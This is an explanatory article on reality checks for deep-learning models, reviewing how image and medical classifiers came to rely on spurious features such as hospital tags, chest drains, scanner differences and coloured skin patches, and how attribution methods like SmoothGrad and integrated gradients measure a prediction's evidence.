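# Reality checks for deep-learning models: when they reveal spurious features

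## What is a reality check, and when is a feature spurious?

In machine learning, a reality check is a test that compares a trained model, or an explanation of it, with something known independently of both: a fact about the data, a simulation whose rules the researcher wrote, the result of a new experiment, or what experts in the field already know. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) use such checks throughout *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, a chapter on methods for explaining neural networks. They call an explanation an "interpretation" only if its method has passed such a check, meaning that the method "faithfully captures some notion of reality". Deep-learning models need these checks because nobody writes down the rules they follow. Instead, training adjusts the numbers in a network's many layers of arithmetic until its outputs fit the examples.

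*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) opens with an imagined case. An engineer receives a trained network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs (X-ray images), and a hospital is about to deploy it. The network is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here arthritis or no arthritis. The engineer does not know that the network bases its answers on a hospital tag in the radiographs. This could happen if, say, one hospital supplied most of the arthritis cases in the training data and tagged its images, while the images of healthy knees came from elsewhere.

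She can measure the network's accuracy on held-out test data, which are labelled examples not used in training. She can also compute an attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and draw the scores over the image as a heatmap. Neither method is sure to expose the tag. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, the tag predicts the label there too, and the network scores well. The heatmap may highlight the tag, but only if she looks at an image that has one and only if the attribution method correctly identifies what the network relied on.

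The tag is a spurious feature: an input feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no meaningful connection to the task. Other names are in use for such features and for the trouble they cause. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among them, and complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. (Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic and in fact picked up signals that had nothing to do with the sums.)

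### Spurious for which task?

Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as input features that encode the output but have no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data for the task. They add that deciding whether a signal qualifies ultimately takes domain expertise. In their example, a hospital tag on a hand radiograph has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. Recognizing this requires knowing what the tag is, because nothing in the pixels marks a feature as spurious.

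Reliance is a different kind of claim because it doesn't depend on medical knowledge. A model relies on a feature if its output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the feature and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the engineer pastes the tag onto a hundred untagged radiographs that the network has classified as healthy, and ninety of them switch to arthritis. This shows that the network relies on the tag. If none of them switch, she has found no reliance in those images, even if the tag and label are strongly correlated in the data.

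Chest drains show how hard the judgement about the task can be. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, commonly treated with a tube, called a drain, that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network for reading chest radiographs from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its AUC for all pneumothoraces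 together was 0.87, which closely matched earlier published work and did not reveal the difference.

Whether the drain counts as spurious depends on what the hospital wants the network for. A drain in the image is good evidence that a doctor has already diagnosed a pneumothorax. Read literally, Adebayo and colleagues' definition might even exclude it, since the disease is the reason the drain is there. A model that sorted an archive into patients who have had a pneumothorax and patients who have not could use drains without harm. But the drain is useless for finding a pneumothorax that nobody has treated yet. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that untreated cases are life-threatening while treated ones are usually benign, so the network was weakest on the patients in most danger.

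The labels complicate this further. Those in ChestX-ray14 were extracted from written radiology reports and were not checked image by image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that some images taken after treatment had positive labels, so it repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel. In an image taken after treatment, the drain may be the most visible feature consistent with the label.

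The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not show whether the networks rely on drains. Cases with drains could be easier for other reasons, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected their greater number and better labels to help. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Its pneumothorax models consistently gave higher scores to images with a drain, across datasets, across sexes and whether or not the label was positive. The strongest evidence comes from the negative cases, where the score is higher although the right answer is no. But this comparison is still between different patients, who may differ in more than the drain. Strict proof would require comparing the same radiograph with and without the drain.

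### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy

Singh and colleagues judge explanations by three standards, which Murdoch, Singh and three co-authors introduced in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019). Singh's doctoral thesis, *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (2022), contains the fullest account. Singh starts there with the two stages at which error can enter, when researchers build a model and when they analyze the finished one. Predictive accuracy applies to the first stage. It is how well the model captures relationships in the data, and researchers usually measure it on held-out examples. Descriptive accuracy applies to the second stage. It is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned, and it is hard to achieve for neural networks because they store relationships in forms that nobody can read directly.

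An explanation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they chose. Singh gives the example of genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different but consistent explanation of the same model. An explanation can still be useful when either kind of accuracy is low, but Singh then asks for outside validation, such as a further experiment.

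Predictive accuracy is how well the model matches the world, and descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation matches the model. In the knee example, a heatmap that highlights the tag has high descriptive accuracy because the network does use the tag, even though it reveals a flaw in the network. A heatmap that highlights the joint would look sensible to a radiologist but misdescribe the network. A radiologist who approves a heatmap because it looks sensible has compared it with the world without checking whether it matches the model.

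### The kinds of check

Singh and colleagues describe predictive accuracy as the most common form of reality check. The other checks they name bear mostly on explanations.

In a simulation, the researcher generates data from a simple process they have defined, trains a model on the data and checks whether the explanation recovers the process. In one of the chapter's simulations, the label depended on whether a single frequency in the input exceeded its median value, and the test was whether an attribution method would rank that frequency first. Over 500 simulated datasets, contextual decomposition, the method the chapter favours, erred 0.4% of the time on average, while three established alternatives erred between 3.6% and 4.2% of the time. Singh and colleagues still call simulation a weaker form of reality check, and accept it as one only if the simulation captures reality well. They also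 require the model to have learned the process almost perfectly. Otherwise, an explanation could be faithful to the model but disagree with the process.

Follow-up experiments go further, because the researcher gathers new data to test what the explanation implies. A check against domain knowledge compares the explanation with what specialists already accept. The chapter applies this check to a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. The attributions peaked at a scale that seems to correspond to galaxy clusters, which cosmologists know are very sensitive to this density. Such agreement is encouraging, but an unfaithful heatmap could also produce it, so it counts for more when the attribution method has passed some other test.

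Human studies measure whether explanations help people do a task. In one study the chapter reports, eleven subjects saw explanations from two networks and had to pick the network that would do better on new examples. One network was accurate, and the researchers had damaged the other by randomising part of its weights, so they knew the right answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people did better than guessing with only one of the four explanation methods. Later tests use planted features, which researchers add to training data on purpose, so the right answer is known there too.

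### Why high accuracy can hide a spurious feature

The most common check, measuring accuracy on held-out test data, is also the easiest for a model to pass while relying on a spurious feature. Developers typically get their test data by splitting off part of the data they collected, and Delzer and Bender observe that such splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Accuracy then stays high throughout development and drops only after deployment, when the feature changes or disappears. Singh anticipates this problem in a thesis, requiring that the data used to measure predictive accuracy resemble the population of interest. Singh also warns that patients from one hospital may not represent patients elsewhere, and says that average accuracy is often not enough.

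Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, measured this effect in pneumonia detection. A network trained on radiographs from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two and 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one training site and 1.2% from the other, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

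The team then assembled training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia cases were split between the two sites. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 at the third hospital. A stronger shortcut, with pneumonia rates of 9.9% at one site and 0.1% at the other, raised the held-out AUC to 0.899 and lowered the AUC at the third hospital to 0.641. The third hospital had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are imprecise (the 0.641 could be anywhere from 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far larger than that uncertainty.

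In an invented test set of 800 knee radiographs, half show arthritis, and the tag appears on 95% of the arthritic knees and 5% of the healthy ones. Model A relies heavily on the tag, while Model B ignores it and is right 90% of the time.

| Label and tag | Images | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis, tag | 380 | 376 (98.9%) | 342 (90%) |
| Arthritis, no tag | 20 | 4 (20%) | 18 (90%) |
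| Healthy, no tag | 380 | 376 (98.9%) | 342 (90%) |
| Healthy, tag | 20 | 8 (40%) | 18 (90%) |
| All images | 800 | 764 (95.5%) | 720 (90%) |

An engineer who compares the averages would pick Model A. Average accuracy is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by its share of the images, and each of the two rare groups has a share of 2.5%. Complete failure on one of them would lower average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If both models were used in a clinic where all four groups are equally common, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, Model A's average would drop to 64.5% and Model B's would stay at 90%.

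Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where a model does worst, reveals the difference before deployment. It is 20% for Model A and 90% for Model B. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured it on real networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For one dataset, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour was the label and gender the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal these gaps, because it was at least 99.9% for both networks even in their worst group.

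The measure requires somebody to name the feature and label the images for it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that, in hospitals, dividing test data by recorded attributes cannot reveal a failure that depends on something missing from the clinical logs. Scores for small groups are also unreliable. In the table, a single image changes a rare group's accuracy by five points, and Delzer and Bender found that scarce minority examples made the choice between models unreliable. A good score on a rare group may not carry over to other data, where the group's make-up can differ. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method had high worst-group accuracy on the original data but lost about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.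 A low score does not establish that the model relies on the feature that defines the group, because the group can be hard for unrelated reasons. Testing for reliance still requires changing the feature itself.

### Four possible outcomes

Explanations are attractive because they seem to need no such labels. A heatmap could, in principle, show the tag to an engineer who had never thought to look for it. Whether it does so reliably depends on two separate facts, which have four possible combinations.

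| | Explanation points to the feature | Explanation does not point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the feature | Detection | Miss |
| Model does not rely on the feature | False alarm | Correct all-clear |

Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious features so that they would know which models relied on them, and they found both kinds of error. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also pointed to spurious features in models that did not rely on them. A miss is not always the method's fault, because, as Delzer and Bender note, not every input contains the feature. For example, a faithful heatmap of a knee image without a tag cannot highlight one.

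After a miss, the hospital deploys a faulty network; after a false alarm, the engineer discards or "repairs" a sound one. Reducing one error can increase the other. A method that highlighted every tag in every image would detect every model that relies on tags, but it would be useless because it would also flag the models that don't. A test of explanations therefore has to include models that do not use the feature. An engineer can see from a single heatmap whether the tag is highlighted (the column of the table), but to find out whether the network relies on it (the row), she has to change the tag and run the network again.

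## Which spurious features have image and medical models been found to use?

Researchers have reported that models use spurious features to classify photographs, radiographs and skin images. Showing that a model relies on a feature requires changing the feature and running the model again, which researchers did in only some of these cases. In the others, the evidence is a lower score at a new hospital, a gap between groups of patients, or a heatmap that highlights something outside the body.

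### Backgrounds and textures in photographs

Many of the early examples come from ordinary photographs. If most training pictures of cows show them in pastures, a network can learn to detect grass and become less accurate on pictures of cows on a beach. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) takes this example from a 2018 study by Beery and colleagues. A subgroup comparison between familiar and unfamiliar settings exposed the problem. Explanations revealed the spurious feature in two other cases from the same decade, a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and one that recognised horses by a copyright tag.

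In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on texture or shape, using edited images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the object that matched the texture, while people mostly named the one that matched the shape. Because shape and texture conflict in these images, the results are good evidence that the networks rely on texture. It is less clear that texture is a spurious feature, since skin texture is a real characteristic of elephants.

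Delzer and Bender explain such results by simplicity bias. When several features predict the label, networks tend to learn the ones that are easiest to fit, which in images are often background textures, colour casts or watermarks. A network can therefore learn the background instead of the animal if the background is easier to fit, even when it predicts the label no better.

Recent studies mostly create the correlation between a misleading feature and the label by choosing the training images, then measure how the network uses it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) did this with handwritten digits, where the misleading feature was stroke thickness, and with chest radiographs, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the misleading feature was the patient's sex. How much the networks relied on the misleading feature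 depended on how strongly it correlated with the label in the training data. Networks trained today can therefore still learn to rely on spurious features when the data allow it. These experiments give little evidence of how often the image models now in use depend on backgrounds, because the experimenters chose the correlation.

### Hospital source in pneumonia models

The medical cases are more informative on that point because nobody created the correlations deliberately. The pneumonia network described earlier scored worse at an outside hospital system than at the two that had supplied its training images. The journal version of that study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), also examined how a network could tell the hospitals apart.

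The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital system from the radiograph alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital. Heatmaps for this network highlighted the corners of the image and, in some images, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital system, because in a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in image processing or file compression could explain this.

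These heatmaps describe the network that recognises hospitals, so they show only that the information was available to the pneumonia network. The scores are better evidence that the pneumonia network used it. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Knowing which hospital system an image came from cannot help to rank patients within that system. Networks trained on a single system scored about the same there (0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH), so pooling the data barely changed how well the network separated sick from healthy patients within each system, while the overall score rose by more than 0.1. Together with the experiment in which the team varied the pneumonia rates, this makes a strong case, although nobody tested it directly by altering the images.

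Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network distinguished portable radiographs taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department also predicts the label. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

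A related feature is the view, whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier trained so that its internal representation would not depend on the view. It predicted better than a standard classifier on data from an outside hospital. This suggests that the standard classifier had used the view, but the evidence is indirect because the change in training could also have helped in other ways.

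### Scanner and patient variables in hip fracture models

Testing on outside data shows that something the network learned fails to carry over, but not what. Matching lets researchers test a specific recorded variable, such as age or scanner. They build a test set in which the patients without the disease resemble those with it on that variable. The variable then no longer predicts the label, so a network that relied on it performs worse.

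*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients, with fractures in 3% of the radiographs. The data also included five patient traits, such as age, recent falls and pain, and 14 features of the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Deep-learning models predicted all 19 variables better than chance from the images alone. They identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and fractures much less accurately (AUC 0.78).

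On a test set with randomly chosen healthy patients, the fracture AUC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex hardly changed it (0.76). Matching on all the patient traits lowered it to 0.67, and also matching on the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than guessing. A separate model that used only the hospital variables reached 0.89, and adding image features did not improve it.

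Matching can also make a test harder for legitimate reasons. For example, a healthy hip in an 80-year-old who has just fallen may be harder to tell from a broken one than a healthy hip in a 30-year-old. But matching on age and sex had only a small effect, which is evidence against that explanation, at least for age. The fully matched set was small, with 411 radiographs from 186 patients, but even the upper end of the interval indicates poor performance. The experiment doesn't show which variables mattered most, because the last step matched on all the hospital variables together.

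Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a second hip fracture network, built by Gale and colleagues at another hospital. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and the fully matched one. The check was less thorough because fewer variables were on record for those patients, but the result suggests that a network can detect hip fractures in radiographs without relying on shortcuts. The results may differ because Badgeley and colleagues took their image features from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, which may have picked up scanner differences more readily than fractures.

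The same network by Gale and colleagues also does worse on one subgroup of fractures, but this gap can be explained without a spurious feature. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist sort the network's test images by type of fracture. The network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see.

### Chest drains, from 2019 to MedCLIP

The chest-drain case also began with a subgroup gap, with an AUC 0.17 higher for pneumothoraces with a drain than for those without. An error review revealed the gap, but such reviews take an expert's time and depend on the expert noticing the pattern, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal activations and compared the group with the most errors to the group with the fewest. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and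 84% of the low-error group. Even without drain labels, a developer could have spotted this difference by looking at the two groups. On a collection of bone radiographs, the same search did not separate images with metal hardware from the rest (29% against 26%).

Since then, many developers have moved to models pre-trained on large collections of images and text. One of these, MedCLIP, was trained on several collections of chest radiographs and on medical text to match images to text by their medical meaning. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a model has still learned the old shortcuts. They froze the part of MedCLIP that processes images, a ResNet-50 network, and attached 17 probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. They placed 16 probes after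 successive blocks of layers and one at the end, and trained each to predict a disease from the activations at that point.

For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with a drain and 0.812 on images without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 of 2019, but the two are not directly comparable because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided only the pneumothorax cases by drain, whereas Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without pneumothorax. If every image in a subgroup shows a drain, the drain cannot help a model rank them, so a model that relied heavily on drains could still show a small gap.

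The second measure was confidence, which Pedersen and colleagues define as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose sharply for patients with a pneumothorax. Boland and colleagues had earlier added artificial shortcuts to medical images and found that localised ones, such as a red square, showed up in late layers, while noise spread over the whole image showed up in early ones. Pedersen and colleagues read the late rise as consistent with a localised shortcut such as a drain. But confidence rose at the same depth for pneumothoraces without a drain, so the network may be recognising the disease itself there. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when the image showed a drain. This is consistent with the model relying on drains if it was predicting pneumothorax for those images, but the confidence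 measure does not show which class it predicted.

The study also compared two makes of scanner in PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital. Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, was about equally common on both (909 and 957 positive test images), and the confidence curves showed no sign of a shortcut. For pneumothorax, 78 of the 82 positive test images came from one make, while the negative images were split almost evenly. With those counts, ranking the images by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73. The model's AUC was 0.875 overall but lower within each make (0.801 and 0.852), as in the pneumonia study. However, the other make had only four positive images, so the figures are too imprecise to show whether the model used a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues add that images from one make carry an "R" in the corner, so they could not tell whether a shortcut would come from the scanner's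 noise or the letter.

Faulty drain labels weaken the study further. For patients without a pneumothorax, the labels came from another network, and when the researchers looked at five images, three labelled as having no drain did contain one. The researchers also trained their probes on ChestX-ray14, so the probes could have learned the link between drains and disease from that dataset, while MedCLIP supplied only activations in which drains were detectable. An earlier study by Sourget and colleagues, as summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, tested six models of the same family without any further training, and all six did better on images with drains. Pre-training on large collections has evidently not made these models immune to the influence of drains, but neither study measured how much MedCLIP relies on them.

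### Text markers and positioning in COVID-19 models

In 2020, researchers trained many networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs and reported high accuracy for several of them. In the training data, all the positive images often came from one source and all the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. The positive images were 408 radiographs that others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from ChestX-ray14. The model lost half of its predictive performance when tested on radiographs from a Spanish region. Models trained on the Spanish data also did poorly on the original dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came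 from the same region. The team tried simpler models and tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but neither change closed the gap. This left spurious features as the most likely explanation.

The researchers used heatmaps to find out which features the networks relied on. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would be, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, the markers for left and right, and arrows added for publication. The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones and vice versa. The GAN changed the appearance of the lungs, which suggests that networks can learn real signs of the disease from these data, but it also added and removed markers and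 altered the image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker more common among positives and fell for the other. Because any edit might affect a network's prediction, they also swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top border of the image, where it tended to appear in positive radiographs, also raised the predicted odds. Of all the medical cases, this one has the most complete evidence, which includes a failed external test, heatmaps, and edits with a control.

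The study also shows a limit of outside test sets. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets, so a model could use it and still score well at the new hospitals. A network could also detect the patient's sex and the view in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues infer from this that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure the share. Half of the performance did not carry over, and some of the rest probably depended on positioning. They did not show that the model used sex or view.

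Researchers can also check data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether networks built to detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate COVID-19 images from negative ones by that property alone. They could on COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, had supplied the positive images for the Spanish data in which DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts. The two results are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection, and because a network that detects sharpness will not detect a marker. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review found few clinically viable COVID-19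 imaging models a year into the pandemic.

### Ink and coloured patches in skin cancer models

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported that these markings affected a network that separates melanomas from harmless moles. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were markings next to them, and its specificity (the share of benign moles it correctly cleared) dropped significantly. Wrongly flagging benign moles leads to unnecessary surgery.

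Coloured patches are the more dangerous feature because they push the prediction towards benign. Some photographs in the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images, show these patches, which are round or oval colour charts stuck next to the lesion. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the archive in which 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) had a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. A network that learns to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion may miss a cancer photographed next to one.

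Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard network, on these images and then tested it on edited ones. They removed the patch from benign images by covering it and having a second network fill the area with artificial skin. They also cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into malignant images, discarding those where the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images. Since the lesion stayed the same, any change in the prediction came from the edit.

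They summarised the changes for the malignant images with the mean absolute deviation:

MAD = (1/n) × Σ | P(malignant, with patch) − P(malignant, without patch) |

Here P is the probability the network assigns and n is the number of images. If pasting in a patch lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4 in one image and from 0.9 to 0.8 in another, the mean absolute deviation is 0.2. This measure does not show whether the probability rose or fell, or whether a diagnosis changed, so Nauta and colleagues also counted how often the probability fell and how often it crossed the threshold between the two classes. In the example, it crosses the threshold only in the first image.

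The network based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and inserting them into malignant images significantly increased misdiagnoses. To check whether the filled-in skin itself affected the predictions, the researchers also filled in random oval areas in images that had never contained a patch and compared the predictions before and after.

### What the cases have in common

| Feature | Task | Effect | Check that exposed it |
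|---|---|---|---|
| Grass in the background | Recognising cows | Lower accuracy in other settings | Subgroup comparison |
| Surface texture | Recognising objects | Networks name the texture over the shape | Edited images |
| Hospital source | Pneumonia | AUC 0.931 at training hospitals, 0.815 outside | Outside test set, then training sets with varied disease rates |
| Patient and hospital variables | Hip fracture | AUC 0.77 unmatched, 0.52 matched | Matched test set |
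| Chest drain | Pneumothorax | AUC 0.94 with drain, 0.77 without | Expert review of errors, then subgroup comparison |
| Chest drain or scanner (MedCLIP) | Pneumothorax | Suggestive, reliance not established | Subgroup comparison and probes |
| Text markers and positioning | COVID-19 | Half of predictive performance lost outside | Outside test set and heatmaps, then edited images |
| Surgical skin markings | Melanoma | Significant drop in specificity | Comparison with and without markings |
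| Coloured patches | Skin cancer | Significant rise in misdiagnoses | Edited images |

Nearly all the medical features in the table come from how a hospital took the image or treated the patient. They became predictive because sick and healthy patients went to different hospitals, were imaged on different scanners or received different treatments. A developer can therefore anticipate some of these features by asking where the positive and negative images came from.

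Heatmaps contributed less to these findings than their popularity suggests. In the pneumonia, hip fracture and pneumothorax cases, the evidence came from scores or from an expert looking at images. In the COVID-19 case, heatmaps helped the researchers decide what to edit, but they already knew from the outside test that something was wrong.

The table is biased because it can only list features that somebody has exposed, and most of these are things a person can see and name. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex or race from a brain scan although clinicians generally cannot. Someone inspecting heatmaps for such a feature would not know what to look for. Their method ranks the regions of the image by attribution, both for the model under test and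 for a second model trained to predict sex, and tests whether the two rankings agree more than expected from a balanced comparison model. They describe the result as correlational evidence.

Automatic searches can also miss problems. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that training pushes networks to ignore variations that do not help with the task, which limits searches that group images by a network's internal activations. Image-quality problems that cause errors may therefore leave little trace in the activations. Drains were easier to find this way, presumably because they predicted the label, so training pushed the network to represent them.

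The pneumonia study, the original study of drains, the COVID-19 models and the MedCLIP study all used images from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than findings on four separate collections would be. Models that pass a check also probably attract less attention. The hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues appears here only because Badgeley and colleagues tested it next to one that failed. The table therefore cannot show what share of medical models rely on spurious features. Models may also rely on features that are missing from the table. Badgeley and colleagues could predict 19 patient and hospital variables from a hip radiograph, but for most of these variables, nobody has separately tested whether models rely on them.

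## How is a model's evidence for a prediction measured?

Methods for explaining a prediction measure different things, even when their results look alike. Some measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, some divide the output among the pixels, and others don't score pixels at all. An engineer checking whether the knee network relies on the hospital tag needs to know which kind of method produced the result she is looking at.

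| Explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | How much would the class score change if a pixel changed slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel add to the score, compared with a blank image? |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels helped to activate units that support the class? |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | Does the score rise when the network's internal activations move towards a named concept? |
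| Influence ranking | Which training examples most affected this prediction? |
| Counterfactual image | What small, realistic change would alter the decision? |
| Contextual decomposition (CD) | How much of the score came from a chosen group of pixels? |
| Transformation importance (TRIM) | How much of the score came from a chosen frequency band or other transformed feature? |

### Methods based on gradients

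An image classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c, given an image x, and picks the class with the highest score. The input gradient is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the arthritis score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses two weaknesses of this measure. One is saturation, where a feature has a large effect overall but changing it very slightly has almost none. Suppose the arthritis score rises by one point as a tag's brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. If the tag's brightness is 2, dimming it slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the tag would lower the score by one point.

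The other weakness is noise. Gradient heatmaps are often speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. In their example, the gradient at one pixel changed significantly along a path of such images, all of which the network classified correctly. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

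SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) × Σ M_c(x + noise)

SmoothGrad worked well with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they judged the results by eye. In 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than plain or integrated gradients, meaning, for instance, that the highlights stayed on the object. This standard is poorly suited to finding spurious features, because a faithful map of a network that relies on the background should highlight the background. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, and estimates that such samples account for up to 12.62% of a SmoothGrad map.

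Integrated gradients deal with saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a baseline image x′, often entirely black, and moves in a straight line to the real image x, adding up the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here i is a pixel, f is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the real image x. For the saturated tag, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the tag's brightness of 2 gives the tag its full score of 1. The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out.

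The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so a black tag would score zero however much the network relied on it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for methods that multiply gradients by pixel values, which can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

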